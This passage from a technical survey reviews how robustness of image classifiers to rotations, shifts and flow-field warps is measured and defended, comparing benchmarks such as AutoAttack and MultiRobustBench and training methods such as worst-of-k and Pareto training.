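Rotating an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners, so low accuracy might come from the missing content instead of the movement. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

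How evaluators fill the corners matters much more for networks trained on warps. Engstrom and colleagues compared black corners with mirror padding, which fills the gap with a reflection of the image. A CIFAR-10 network trained on warps with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid with black corners, but 40.6% under one with mirrored corners. A network trained with mirrored corners kept 54.0% when the test used mirrored corners and 41.5% when it used black ones. Each network had partly learned to cope with one kind of padding, so testing with only that padding would not have shown the drop of 12 to 19 points.

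Small differences in accuracy in these experiments deserve little weight. In the padding comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 8.1% under the grid with black corners, but in the main comparison it scored 2.8%, although the network and the attack appear to be the same.

Interpolation can also affect the score. The CIFAR-10 grid includes shifts of 1.5 pixels, which blur the image as well as move it, and either effect could make the network fail. Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, so an evaluator can use them to tell the two effects apart.

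Budgets are hard to compare between attacks, and equal budgets for stAdv and the elastic attack don't allow equal movement. The stAdv budget limits how far each pixel finally moves, while the elastic attack's budget limits the raw displacements before a Gaussian filter smooths them. If the raw displacements were ε or −ε at random, the filter that Kang and colleagues use for 224-pixel images would shrink them to about 0.09ε on average. An optimised field would shrink less, because the attacker can make neighbouring pixels move together.

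In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) test networks at the usual stAdv budget of 0.05, which they describe as the bound from the original stAdv paper. In that paper, 0.05 was only the weight of the smoothness penalty.

### Attack success rate

Papers that introduce attacks often report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *Frame the adversary* (2026) defines this rate as the share of adversarial examples that fool the network. The success rate and robust accuracy often have different denominators, so subtracting one from 100% may not give the other.

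Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 810 of those 900. The attack's success rate on correctly labelled images is 810/900 = 90%. Robust accuracy counts all 1,000 images, and the network still labels 90 of them correctly under attack, so it is 9%, not the 10% obtained by subtracting the success rate from 100%. This difference grows as clean accuracy falls. If the network had labelled only 500 images correctly before the attack, the same success rate would give a robust accuracy of 5%.

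Targeted attacks can widen the gap much further. If an attack is meant to make the network classify a cat as a truck and the network classifies it as a dog, the attack counts as a failure, but the network is still wrong. Robust accuracy can therefore be zero even when the targeted success rate is only 40%.

### Defences that mislead the search

All these checks become harder when a defence interferes with the attacker's gradients. For example, a defence might round pixel values so that small changes have no effect until they cross a threshold. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and a gradient search makes no progress even if damaging warps are common. This effect, called gradient masking, raises measured robust accuracy without making the network more robust.

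An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. If one stage has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real stage when computing the output but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. With x′ as the warped image, y as the correct label and r₁ to r_m as m random draws of the defence's choices, the averaged gradient is

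(1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(x′; rᵢ), y)

A direction that raises the loss for only one draw mostly cancels out, and a direction that works for most draws remains.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows, in tests with pixel noise, how much measured accuracy can depend on the attack. Its defence, SAFER, combines a network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. Against adversarial images made on a different network, the system's accuracy was about 73% with SAFER and 3% to 5% without it. Most of that advantage disappeared when the attacker averaged gradients over eight fresh sets of random alterations at each step.

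However, adaptive attacks are not always the strongest. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared an ordinary gradient attack with an adaptive one on a system that spots defective products. The score was the chance that the system rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, the ordinary attack lowered the score from 97.7% to 76.2%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 67.1%. On another, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, with a score of 61.8% compared with 62.5% under the adaptive attack. Evaluators should therefore run both and keep the worse result for each image.

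In pixel attacks, a common sign of gradient masking is that random search beats gradient search. This test doesn't work for rotations and shifts, because random search beats gradient search there even on undefended networks. Masking also matters less for these warps, since a grid search needs no gradients. For flow fields, an evaluator can compare stAdv with an attack that uses only the network's outputs, such as STBA. If STBA fools the network more often under comparable limits, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

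Measured robust accuracy can be too low in only one case, when a grid search is used on a defence that behaves randomly. Suppose a defence gives the right answer 99% of the time at every allowed warp. If an evaluator tries each of the 775 warps once, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁷⁷⁵, or more than 99.9%. The image would then count as a failure, although no warp reliably fools the defence. The evaluator can correct for this by picking the most damaging warp and testing it again with fresh random draws. But if the attacker can submit images repeatedly and needs only one error, the chance errors should count.

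### Benchmarks

For pixel attacks, evaluators have a common starting point in AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- APGD with a standard loss, a gradient search that sets its own step size
- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a different loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and needs no gradients

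AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators ran it on more than 50 defended networks and often found that the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. *RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. But AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that lowered accuracy further on 16 of 20 defended networks.

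In the first version of ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of unfamiliar attacks, Kang and colleagues scored a network against each attack at six budgets:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies from networks trained on that attack)

If a network's six accuracies sum to 150 points and those of the specially trained networks sum to 300, its UAR is 50. Dividing by the specially trained networks' total keeps a network from scoring low simply because an attack is hard. The overall score, mUAR, averaged the UAR over six attacks, and only the elastic attack was a warp.

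Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt the benchmark with eighteen new attacks. The main score, UA2, is now the plain average of a network's accuracies against eight core attacks. Each attack has low, medium and high budgets, and UA2 normally uses the medium one. Kaufmann and colleagues give the attacker full access to the network, require defences to allow gradients, and forbid training on the test attacks.

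The elastic attack is again the only core attack that simply warps the image, so it makes up one eighth of UA2. The average can therefore be a poor guide to a network's accuracy against warps. A vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ noise had a higher UA2 than a large ConvNeXt-V2 network (25.8% versus 17.7%) but a lower accuracy against elastic warps (26.3% versus 42.5%). For studying warps, the elastic column of ImageNet-UA is more informative than the average.

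An average also differs from union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If a network scores 50% against each of two attacks, its average is 50%, but its union accuracy could be anywhere from zero, if the attacks fool it on different images, to 50%, if they fool it on the same ones. The 2025 work by Dai and colleagues reports union accuracy, which better matches an attacker who can choose the method.

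Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, cover warps more fully. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack, including stAdv and elastic warps, at 20 strengths each. Their main measure is the competitiveness ratio:

CR = 100 × (the network's accuracy against an attack) / (the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack)

One leaderboard ranks networks by their average CR over all 180 combinations of attack and strength, and another ranks them by their lowest CR. The top network on the first averaged 67.8, but the top score on the second was only 3.3. A CR of 3.3 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

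Warps were the hardest attacks for these networks. The best average CR was 50.4 against stAdv and 38.5 against elastic warps. None of the defences had trained on either attack. Since CR compares each network with one trained on the attack being tested, these low scores mean that the defences fell far short of the robustness that such training can achieve.

The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, is harder to use. It compares pairs of attacks that are about equally difficult, dividing the gap in the network's accuracy by the gap in difficulty. A tiny gap in difficulty can therefore produce a very large value. For example, if accuracy differs by 30 points and difficulty by 0.01 points, the result is 3,000. The network with the best average CR had a stability constant of 1,901.

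MultiRobustBench accepts only networks that make no random choices, have usable gradients and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules keep the attacks reliable, but they exclude many purification defences and any defence that votes over randomly warped copies of the input. Testing those defences requires adaptive attacks designed for them.

No test for warps matches AutoAttack. ImageNet-UA includes one warp attack and MultiRobustBench two, each with a single search method, so neither has a second method to find warps that the first misses. Neither includes a grid of rotations and shifts, and researchers haven't settled on one set of budgets. AutoAttack itself doesn't test warps. *Frame the adversary* calls it "spatial-based", but only because it changes pixels rather than an image's frequencies. AutoAttack is also hard to adapt to warps. Theau and Ducoffe dropped FAB because it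 needs class labels, and Square Attack because square patches don't resemble camera motion. That left APGD, which did no better than random search.

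## Defences against pixel noise when the image is warped

Most well-tested defences use adversarial training with pixel noise, which doesn't move the image's content. This training gives partial protection against flow fields and almost none against rotations and shifts. Some protection against warps is plausible because a warp also changes pixel values, and because training on noise may force the network to rely on sturdier features.

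### Warps made for an undefended network

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv, a warping attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against pixel noise in three ways. The first used noise from a single gradient step, the second also used noise made on other networks, and the third used the many-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. The noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, on a scale of 0 to 255. stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, while two pixel attacks succeeded on at most 9% of MNIST images and 5% to 23% of CIFAR-10 images.

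The stAdv figures probably understate how well an attacker with access to the defended network would do. Xiao and colleagues call their setting white-box, but they seem to have made the warps using undefended networks and then tested the defended ones on the resulting images. They write that they tested examples "generated against" the same five networks they had already attacked without defences.

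Xiao and colleagues' results for pixel attacks support this reading. On CIFAR-10 networks with many-step noise training, their stronger pixel attack succeeded on only 14% to 21% of images. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues directly attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training and the same noise limit. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 45%, so the attack fooled about 44% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. Part of this difference may instead be because Xiao and colleagues' attacks were targeted.

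If the warps did come from undefended networks, an attacker with access to the defended network could succeed at least 28% to 50% of the time, by reusing the same warps or searching for better ones. Subtracting these rates from 100% therefore gives at best an upper limit on robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also show that direct access can make an attack much more successful. After they blurred warped CIFAR-10 images with a small averaging filter, undefended networks labelled 45% to 50% of them correctly, but when they repeated the attack with the filter included, it succeeded nearly every time.

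The comparison between stAdv and the pixel attacks is fairer, since all three seem to have faced the same disadvantage. But stAdv's displacement had no size limit, unlike the noise, so stAdv may have done better partly because it could make larger changes. Later tests attacked defended networks directly and under fixed limits. In MultiRobustBench, the best defended network averaged about half the accuracy of a small network trained on stAdv, so it had partial protection.

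### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained against ℓ∞ noise on their grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and on rotations and shifts separately. The table gives the percentage of images the networks labelled correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | Grid of shifts | Grid of rotations | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
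| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, the noise-trained network did much worse under the full grid than the network trained without noise, and shifts account for the difference. Noise training lowered accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%, but raised accuracy under rotations alone by a percentage point.

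The design of the networks may explain some of this drop. The ordinary MNIST network averages each feature over the whole image before choosing a label, which makes it less sensitive to position. It is unclear from Engstrom and colleagues' description whether the noise-trained network had the same design. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran the same kind of grid on MNIST networks with Mądry and colleagues' design. Their ordinary network scored 0.0% and their noise-trained one 0.2%. The drop from 26.0% to 1.2% is therefore weak evidence that noise training itself makes MNIST networks more vulnerable to warps.

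Tramèr and Boneh also found that the first layer of a noise-trained MNIST network had learned thresholds at pixel values of about 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so noise of up to 0.3 rarely pushes one across a threshold. This defends well against small changes in brightness, but it does not protect against moving a pen stroke, because the pixels in the stroke's new position change from 0 to 1.

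On CIFAR-10, most of the difference between the two networks comes from their accuracy on unaltered images. The noise-trained network mislabels a fifth of these, and they count as failures under every warp. Among the images each network labels correctly when unaltered, the ordinary network withstands the grid of shifts on 71% and the noise-trained one on 74%. For rotations, the figures are 27% and 26%, so noise training has hardly changed the network's robustness to either shifts or rotations.

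### A task in which the two defences conflict

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could ever resist both noise and warps. They studied an artificial task in which each "image" is a list of random numbers and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²)
x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), where η = α/√d

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose α = 2 and d = 200. The strong feature x₀ then has mean +1 or −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. Each weak feature has mean +0.14 or −0.14 and standard deviation 1, so its sign is correct about 56% of the time. The sum of all 200 weak features is as reliable as x₀.

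The pixel attacker may change each number by up to 2η, or 0.28. This is enough to move the average of every weak feature from +0.14 to −0.14, which makes their sum point to the wrong label. The same change moves the average of x₀ only from 1 to 0.72. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore has an error rate of at most 8% under noise.

The warp attacker can swap x₀ with the number at one of N nearby positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and adds up the remaining weak features has an error rate of at most 5% under these swaps.

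Neither classifier withstands the other attack. The warp attacker can hide x₀ because the weak features vary so much. In an image with the label +1, some of the 48 other numbers nearby are usually close to −1. The attacker puts one of them in x₀'s place, and the real x₀ then looks like an ordinary weak feature. The image now appears to have a strong feature for −1 and weak features for +1.

This leads to a conflict that no cleverer classifier can avoid. Consider an image whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. It could be a +1 image after a noise attack or a −1 image after a warp, and the two look almost identical. Whichever label a classifier gives, it will be right in one case and wrong in the other. Its accuracy under noise and its accuracy under warps therefore add up to little more than 100%. Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh puts this as a bound on every classifier:

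average error under the two attacks ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of positions grows. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh calculate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%, although a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%. They call two kinds of attack "mutually exclusive perturbations" if no classifier has a lower average error than one that always gives the same answer, whose average error here is 50%. Noise and warps come close to meeting this definition.

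### Comparing the task with real images

The assumption about weak features has some support. Noise training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as expected if networks have to give up features that are useful but easy to reverse. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, this accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.0% with a noise budget of 4/255. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 92.9% to 80.1% with a budget of 8/255.

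The result also depends on the size of the noise. A budget of 2η reverses the weak features, but a budget of η would only bring their averages to zero. A noisy +1 image would then have a strong feature for +1 and uninformative weak features, so a classifier could often tell it apart from a warped −1 image.

The assumption about hiding x₀ fits real images badly. In the artificial task, the strong feature is a single number and the weak features are independent and interchangeable, so a swap is almost undetectable. In a photograph, a strong feature such as a wheel covers many pixels. A shift moves them all together, so the hub and rim keep their arrangement. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, so they can in principle detect the wheel wherever it is in the image.

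Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their task is much simpler than classifying real data. They suspect that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that share some of the task's properties. If so, the conflict comes from what current networks learn and needn't apply to every possible classifier of photographs.

### Training on noise and warps together

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on both pixel noise and warping. For each training image, they made a noisy version and a warped version, using the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for the warp. The "max" strategy trains only on the version with the higher loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on both and averages their losses. Each added attack increases the computation for both strategies, because training runs every attack on every image.

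The CIFAR-10 tests used noise of up to 4/255 and warps made up of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on noise scored 71.0% accuracy under noise and about 9% under warps. A network trained only on warps scored about 83% under warps and 0.0% under noise. An ordinary network, trained on neither, scored 0.0% under noise and 5.9% under warps, so each kind of training did little or nothing against the other attack.

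The next table compares the jointly trained networks with an ideal network, which loses no robustness from joint training and so does as well against each attack as the specialist for that attack. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and measure | "Avg" | "Max" | No cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average accuracy | 87.3 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| MNIST, union accuracy | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, average accuracy | 73.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
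| CIFAR-10, union accuracy | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |

The better strategy in each row falls about 4 to 8 points short of the ideal. The shortfall is far larger in the artificial task, where separate classifiers exceed 90% accuracy but no single classifier can average more than about 57.5%. Robustness to noise and robustness to warps are therefore far from mutually exclusive on these two datasets.

Average accuracy measures the loss in robustness more clearly than union accuracy does. The ideal union accuracy of 71.0% on CIFAR-10 is possible only if every image that fails under warps also fails under noise. If the failures were independent, two specialists with accuracies of 71.0% and 82.6% would both succeed on only about 59% of images. Some of the shortfall in union accuracy may therefore arise because the two attacks succeed on different images. The differences are also uncertain because Tramèr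 and Boneh used 1,000 test images, so each CIFAR-10 union figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the shortfall, although they didn't test this.

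The paper also describes a simple way to reach the ideal average on CIFAR-10. The warps leave black pixels at the edges, so a program could send images with black edges to the warp-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. This would give an average accuracy of 76.8% without any new training. However, an attacker could warp an image slightly and then add noise, and the program would send it to the warp-trained network, which has no resistance to noise.

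### Mixing noise with a warp

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who chooses either noise or a warp for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines the two, using a share β of the warp budget and 1 − β of the noise budget. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 2/255.

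An attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of pixel noise against a linear classifier, which labels an image by the sign of a weighted sum. Half the budget of each kind does half the damage of each, so the total can't exceed the damage from the more harmful kind at full strength. Theorem 4 shows that mixing noise with a warp can cause strictly more errors than choosing either noise or a warp for each image. This holds on the artificial task when the linear classifier gives every feature a positive weight, with the largest on x₀, and the attacker can move x₀ to more than two positions.

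The proof constructs an image on which only the mixed attack works. If the classifier's score is measured in units of the damage that full-strength noise can do, and a +1 image has a score of 1.1, noise alone lowers the score to 0.1, and so does the best swap. Neither changes the label, because the score must fall below zero. The swap exchanges x₀ with its neighbour, which uses only 2 of the 49 positions, or about 4% of the warp budget. The attacker still has 96% of the noise budget, so the mixed attack lowers the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86.

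Theorem 4 guarantees only that some such images exist, and real networks aren't linear. The key step in the proof is that a small part of the warp budget can cause most of the damage. This is plausible for photographs, since a one-pixel shift can change the label a network gives an image, and a larger warp isn't always more harmful than a smaller one.

Tramèr and Boneh found the same effect in their "max" networks. The mixed attack lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise, whose size is the sum of all the changes to pixel values. Mixing those two lowered its accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The mixed attack that included warps tried random rotations and shifts, so a more thorough search could lower accuracy further.

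In earlier work, Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker use the full budget for both pixel noise and warping. The loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. They took this as a sign that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. Good scores on separate tests for noise and warps can therefore overstate safety against an attacker who combines them.

### Wider rotations and stronger noise

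Under the full grid, the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is already close to zero, so noise training could hardly make it worse. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using random rotations and shifts, which reduce accuracy less. They measured how often a network gave an image the same label before and after a random warp. As they raised the noise budget in training from 0 to 8/255, the labels matched less often on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The same happened on MNIST with larger noise budgets. Conversely, networks trained on wider rotations became easier to fool with noise.

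The conflict is less clear in their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage accuracy on images with noise of up to 8/255, unaltered images, and images randomly rotated by up to 180 degrees.

| Training | Noise | Unaltered | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 92.9 | 34.0 |
| Rotations only | 0.0 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Noise only | 44.9 | 80.1 | 33.1 |
| Noise, then rotations | 0.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
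| Rotations, then noise | 45.8 | 81.0 | 33.2 |
| Both from the start | 32.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 37.2 | 66.6 | 63.0 |

Noise training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only 1 point, but accuracy on unaltered images by 13. Training on rotations couldn't reduce noise resistance much at this budget, because the ordinary network had almost none.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in an artificial task, but it is weaker than it first appears. In this task, a strong feature x₀ equals the correct label with probability p. It sits at the centre of the image, so rotations don't move it. The weak features form a pattern that rotations rearrange. They prove that if a classifier's error under noise is at most e, its accuracy on randomly rotated images is at most e × p/(1 − p). They conclude that a classifier can't be highly robust to both noise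 and rotation.

However, a classifier that reads only x₀ has accuracy p under both attacks, since the noise is too small to flip x₀ and the rotation leaves it in place. If p is 0.95, this classifier scores 95% on both tests, which the bound allows because 0.05 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.95. Their inequalities imply that no classifier can have accuracy above p under noise, but that limit holds with or without rotation. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* gives a tighter bound, but its most striking case requires accuracy under noise to approach 100% while p approaches 1/2, which is impossible because accuracy under noise cannot exceed p.

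The theorem therefore mainly describes a conflict between resisting noise and using fragile features. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 does describe a conflict between resisting noise and resisting warps, because their attacker can hide the strong feature.

### Why flow fields differ from rotations

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that the effect of noise training depends on the kind of warp. They scored each network by its average accuracy over several attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised the score against flow fields from 9.3% to 72.3%, but lowered it against affine warps, such as rotations and shifts, from 57.3% to 18.9%. They found the same pattern on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects.

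The benefit against flow fields is plausible, but Sun and colleagues' attack probably exaggerates it. They replaced stAdv's smoothness penalty with a limit on each displacement, so neighbouring pixels could move in unrelated directions. They observed that the attack mostly rearranged pixels locally, especially where colours change sharply. Noise training should help against such an attack because it resembles pixel noise concentrated at edges. Smoother warps are a harder test, as Kang and colleagues showed with large elastic warps.

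Noise training may seem to make models more vulnerable to affine warps largely because of how the warps are found. Sun and colleagues used a gradient search. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise training also seemed harmful under a gradient search, but not under a grid search. Noise training may make damaging rotations easier to find by gradient without making them more common.

To explain their results, Sun and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class. Noise-trained networks relied on relatively few pixels, mostly around the outline of the object. Networks trained on flow fields also relied on outlines, though less cleanly. Networks trained on affine warps relied on many more pixels. This fits the idea that training on noise and training on flow fields lead networks to use similar features, while training on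 rotations leads them to use others, but the maps don't show that these differences cause the differences in robustness.

### Reducing the cost

On CIFAR-10, resistance to noise and resistance to rotations are close to independent in networks trained for only one of them. A network trained for both loses some resistance to each. The size of the loss depends heavily on how the training combines them, which suggests that better training can reduce it.

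Training a network against noise and rotations in separate stages fails because the second stage removes the robustness gained in the first. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network on noise and then on rotations, its accuracy under noise dropped to 0.0%. When they reversed the order, accuracy on rotated images fell to 33.2%, about the same as without rotation training.

Training on both rotations and noise from the start works better but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 54.6%. Kamath and colleagues improved on this by increasing the limits on rotation and noise gradually, from 120 degrees and 2/255 to 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally to 180 degrees and 8/255. They made each increase when they reduced the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. When they started with a network already trained on rotations, accuracy was 4 points higher under noise,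 12 points higher on unaltered images and 9 points higher on rotated ones than with training on both at full strength.

Raising the noise gradually seems to matter more than widening the rotations gradually. With rotations fixed at 180 degrees and only the noise increasing, accuracy was 62.2% on unaltered images and 61.1% on rotated ones. With the noise fixed at 8/255 and only the rotations widening, the figures were 58.1% and 55.5%.

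The best combined network was still about 8 points less accurate than the noise-trained network under noise, and about 21 points less accurate than the rotation-trained network on rotated images. These gaps are much larger than the loss of about 4 points in average accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh found, but Kamath and colleagues allowed twice as much noise and six times the range of rotation. Their noise test used only 10 gradient steps. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, using 100 steps lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for the noise-trained network and by less than half a point for the network trained on both noise and rotation from the start. The rotations were random, so accuracy under the worst rotation could be much lower.

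Sun and colleagues instead adjust the weight of each attack during training. They combine four losses, on unaltered images, noise, flow fields and affine warps, with weights that sum to 1. At each step, they choose the weights that make the weighted losses as equal as possible while keeping the total weighted loss from the three attacks at a set level, r. Without the constraint set by r, an attack with three times the loss of another would get roughly a third of the other's weight. Balancing the losses keeps the strongest attack from dominating, and a higher r puts more emphasis on robustness. They call the method Pareto training, after the term for a balance in which no goal can improve without harming another.

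With moderate noise in training, Pareto training beat the "avg" strategy on CIFAR-10 by only about 2 points under noise, half a point under flow fields and 1 point under affine warps. Its advantage was larger when the training noise was much stronger, with a limit of 16/255. One version of Pareto training then reached 82.6% on unaltered images, compared with 56.4% for "avg". It also did 15 points better under affine warps, but 10 points worse under noise. Better weighting can therefore avoid a large loss in clean accuracy, but the defender still has to choose which attacks to prioritise. The scores for affine warps also depend on the same unreliable gradient search.

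More recent results also suggest that training against several attacks needn't reduce clean accuracy. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), such training raised a CIFAR-10 network's average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8% and its clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.3%. Training with a plain average over the attacks did almost as well, reaching 51.5% robust and 84.6% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy figures average over pixel attacks and attacks labelled "semantic", so they don't show how much of the gain applies to warps.

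The design of the network may help too. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks with layers built for rotation and scaling resisted pixel attacks better than standard networks, even without adversarial training. This suggests that a network can handle movement well without becoming weaker against noise. But Kamath and colleagues found that rotation-equivariant networks also became easier to fool with noise when trained on wider rotations, so the benefit may depend on how the network is trained. Dai and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap between attacks in another way, by penalising large changes in the network's logits during training.

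## Training on warped images

A defender can train a network on warped images to help it withstand warps. Searching exhaustively for the worst warp of every image at every step would take far too long, so researchers use three faster procedures. Random augmentation trains on one randomly warped copy of each image. Worst-of-k training draws k random warps of each image and trains on the most damaging one. Flow-field training uses gradients to optimise a dense warp, much as stAdv does.

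### One random warp or the worst of ten

A normal training step runs the network forwards to get its output, then backwards to get the gradients that update it. Random augmentation adds almost nothing to this. In the worst-of-10 training of Engstrom and colleagues, each step has more work to do:

1. Draw ten rotations and shifts at random from the allowed range.
2. Run the network forwards on all ten warped copies of the image.
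3. Run it backwards only on the copy with the highest loss, and update the network.

That makes eleven runs instead of two, or about six times the computation. By the same count, searching the grid of 775 warps at every step would make training nearly 400 times as slow.

Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on the range of rotations and shifts used in the test (up to 30 degrees and about 10% of the image size) and others on a wider range (up to 40 degrees and about 13%). The table gives the percentage of images each network labelled correctly when tested on the narrower range.

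| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, one random warp | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, one random warp | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random warps | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Random warps, wider range | 88.8 | 91.2 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 33.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
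| Worst of 10, wider range | 91.0 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 50.2 |

On MNIST, random augmentation almost solves the problem, raising grid accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%. Worst-of-10 training added only another 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy by 10 points more than augmentation did. On ImageNet, augmentation gained 1.5 points over standard training, while worst-of-10 training gained 21.

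### Why random warps did so little on ImageNet

Random augmentation lowers the average loss over all the allowed warps, but the grid search succeeds if it finds a single warp that the network misclassifies. Suppose a network misclassifies an image under 2% of the allowed warps. Random augmentation draws one of these about once in every 50 passes through the training data, and in the other 49 the network trains on warps it already classifies correctly. If training instead draws ten warps per pass, the chance of finding at least one that the network misclassifies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and the network then trains on that warp.

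The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10, where augmentation helped a great deal, so the two cases must differ in some other way. One difference is that an ordinary random warp lowers the standard network's accuracy by 32 points on CIFAR-10 but only 13 on ImageNet. Augmentation therefore had many common errors to correct on CIFAR-10, whereas a larger share of the errors on ImageNet came from rare warps that augmentation seldom samples.

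The augmented ImageNet network also lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images, and each of those errors also counts as an error under the grid. Among the images that each network labels correctly when unaltered, the standard network withstands the grid on 41%, the augmented one on 50% and the worst-of-10 one on 69%. Augmentation therefore made the network more robust, but the loss of accuracy on unaltered images hid most of the gain.

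That loss may have occurred because the random warps replaced the random crops used in standard ImageNet training, which move the object about in the frame. Under a grid of shifts alone, the standard network scored 60.4%, a network trained without the crops scored 45.2%, and the augmented network scored 45.7%. Engstrom and colleagues don't say whether the warps replaced the crops. If so, the fairer comparison is with the network trained without crops, which scored only 16.5% under the full grid. The augmented network scored roughly twice that.

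Results for random augmentation were much more favourable in *Beyond Lp Norms*, a Microsoft study by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang. They trained networks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and found that using one random transformation per image gave about the same robust accuracy as using the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation. Training on random rotations raised accuracy under rotation attacks from 50% to 82.7%.

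Their test was easier in two ways. It used ten classes instead of 1,000, so there were fewer wrong labels a network could give an image. The attacker also tried 50 random settings instead of a grid, and random settings can miss rare damaging warps. The choice of test matters especially for augmented networks. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 79.9% against the worst of ten random warps and 58.9% against the grid. The Microsoft result is therefore good evidence that augmentation removes common failures with little extra computation, but weak evidence that it matches worst-of-k training against a thorough attacker.

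### Voting over random warps

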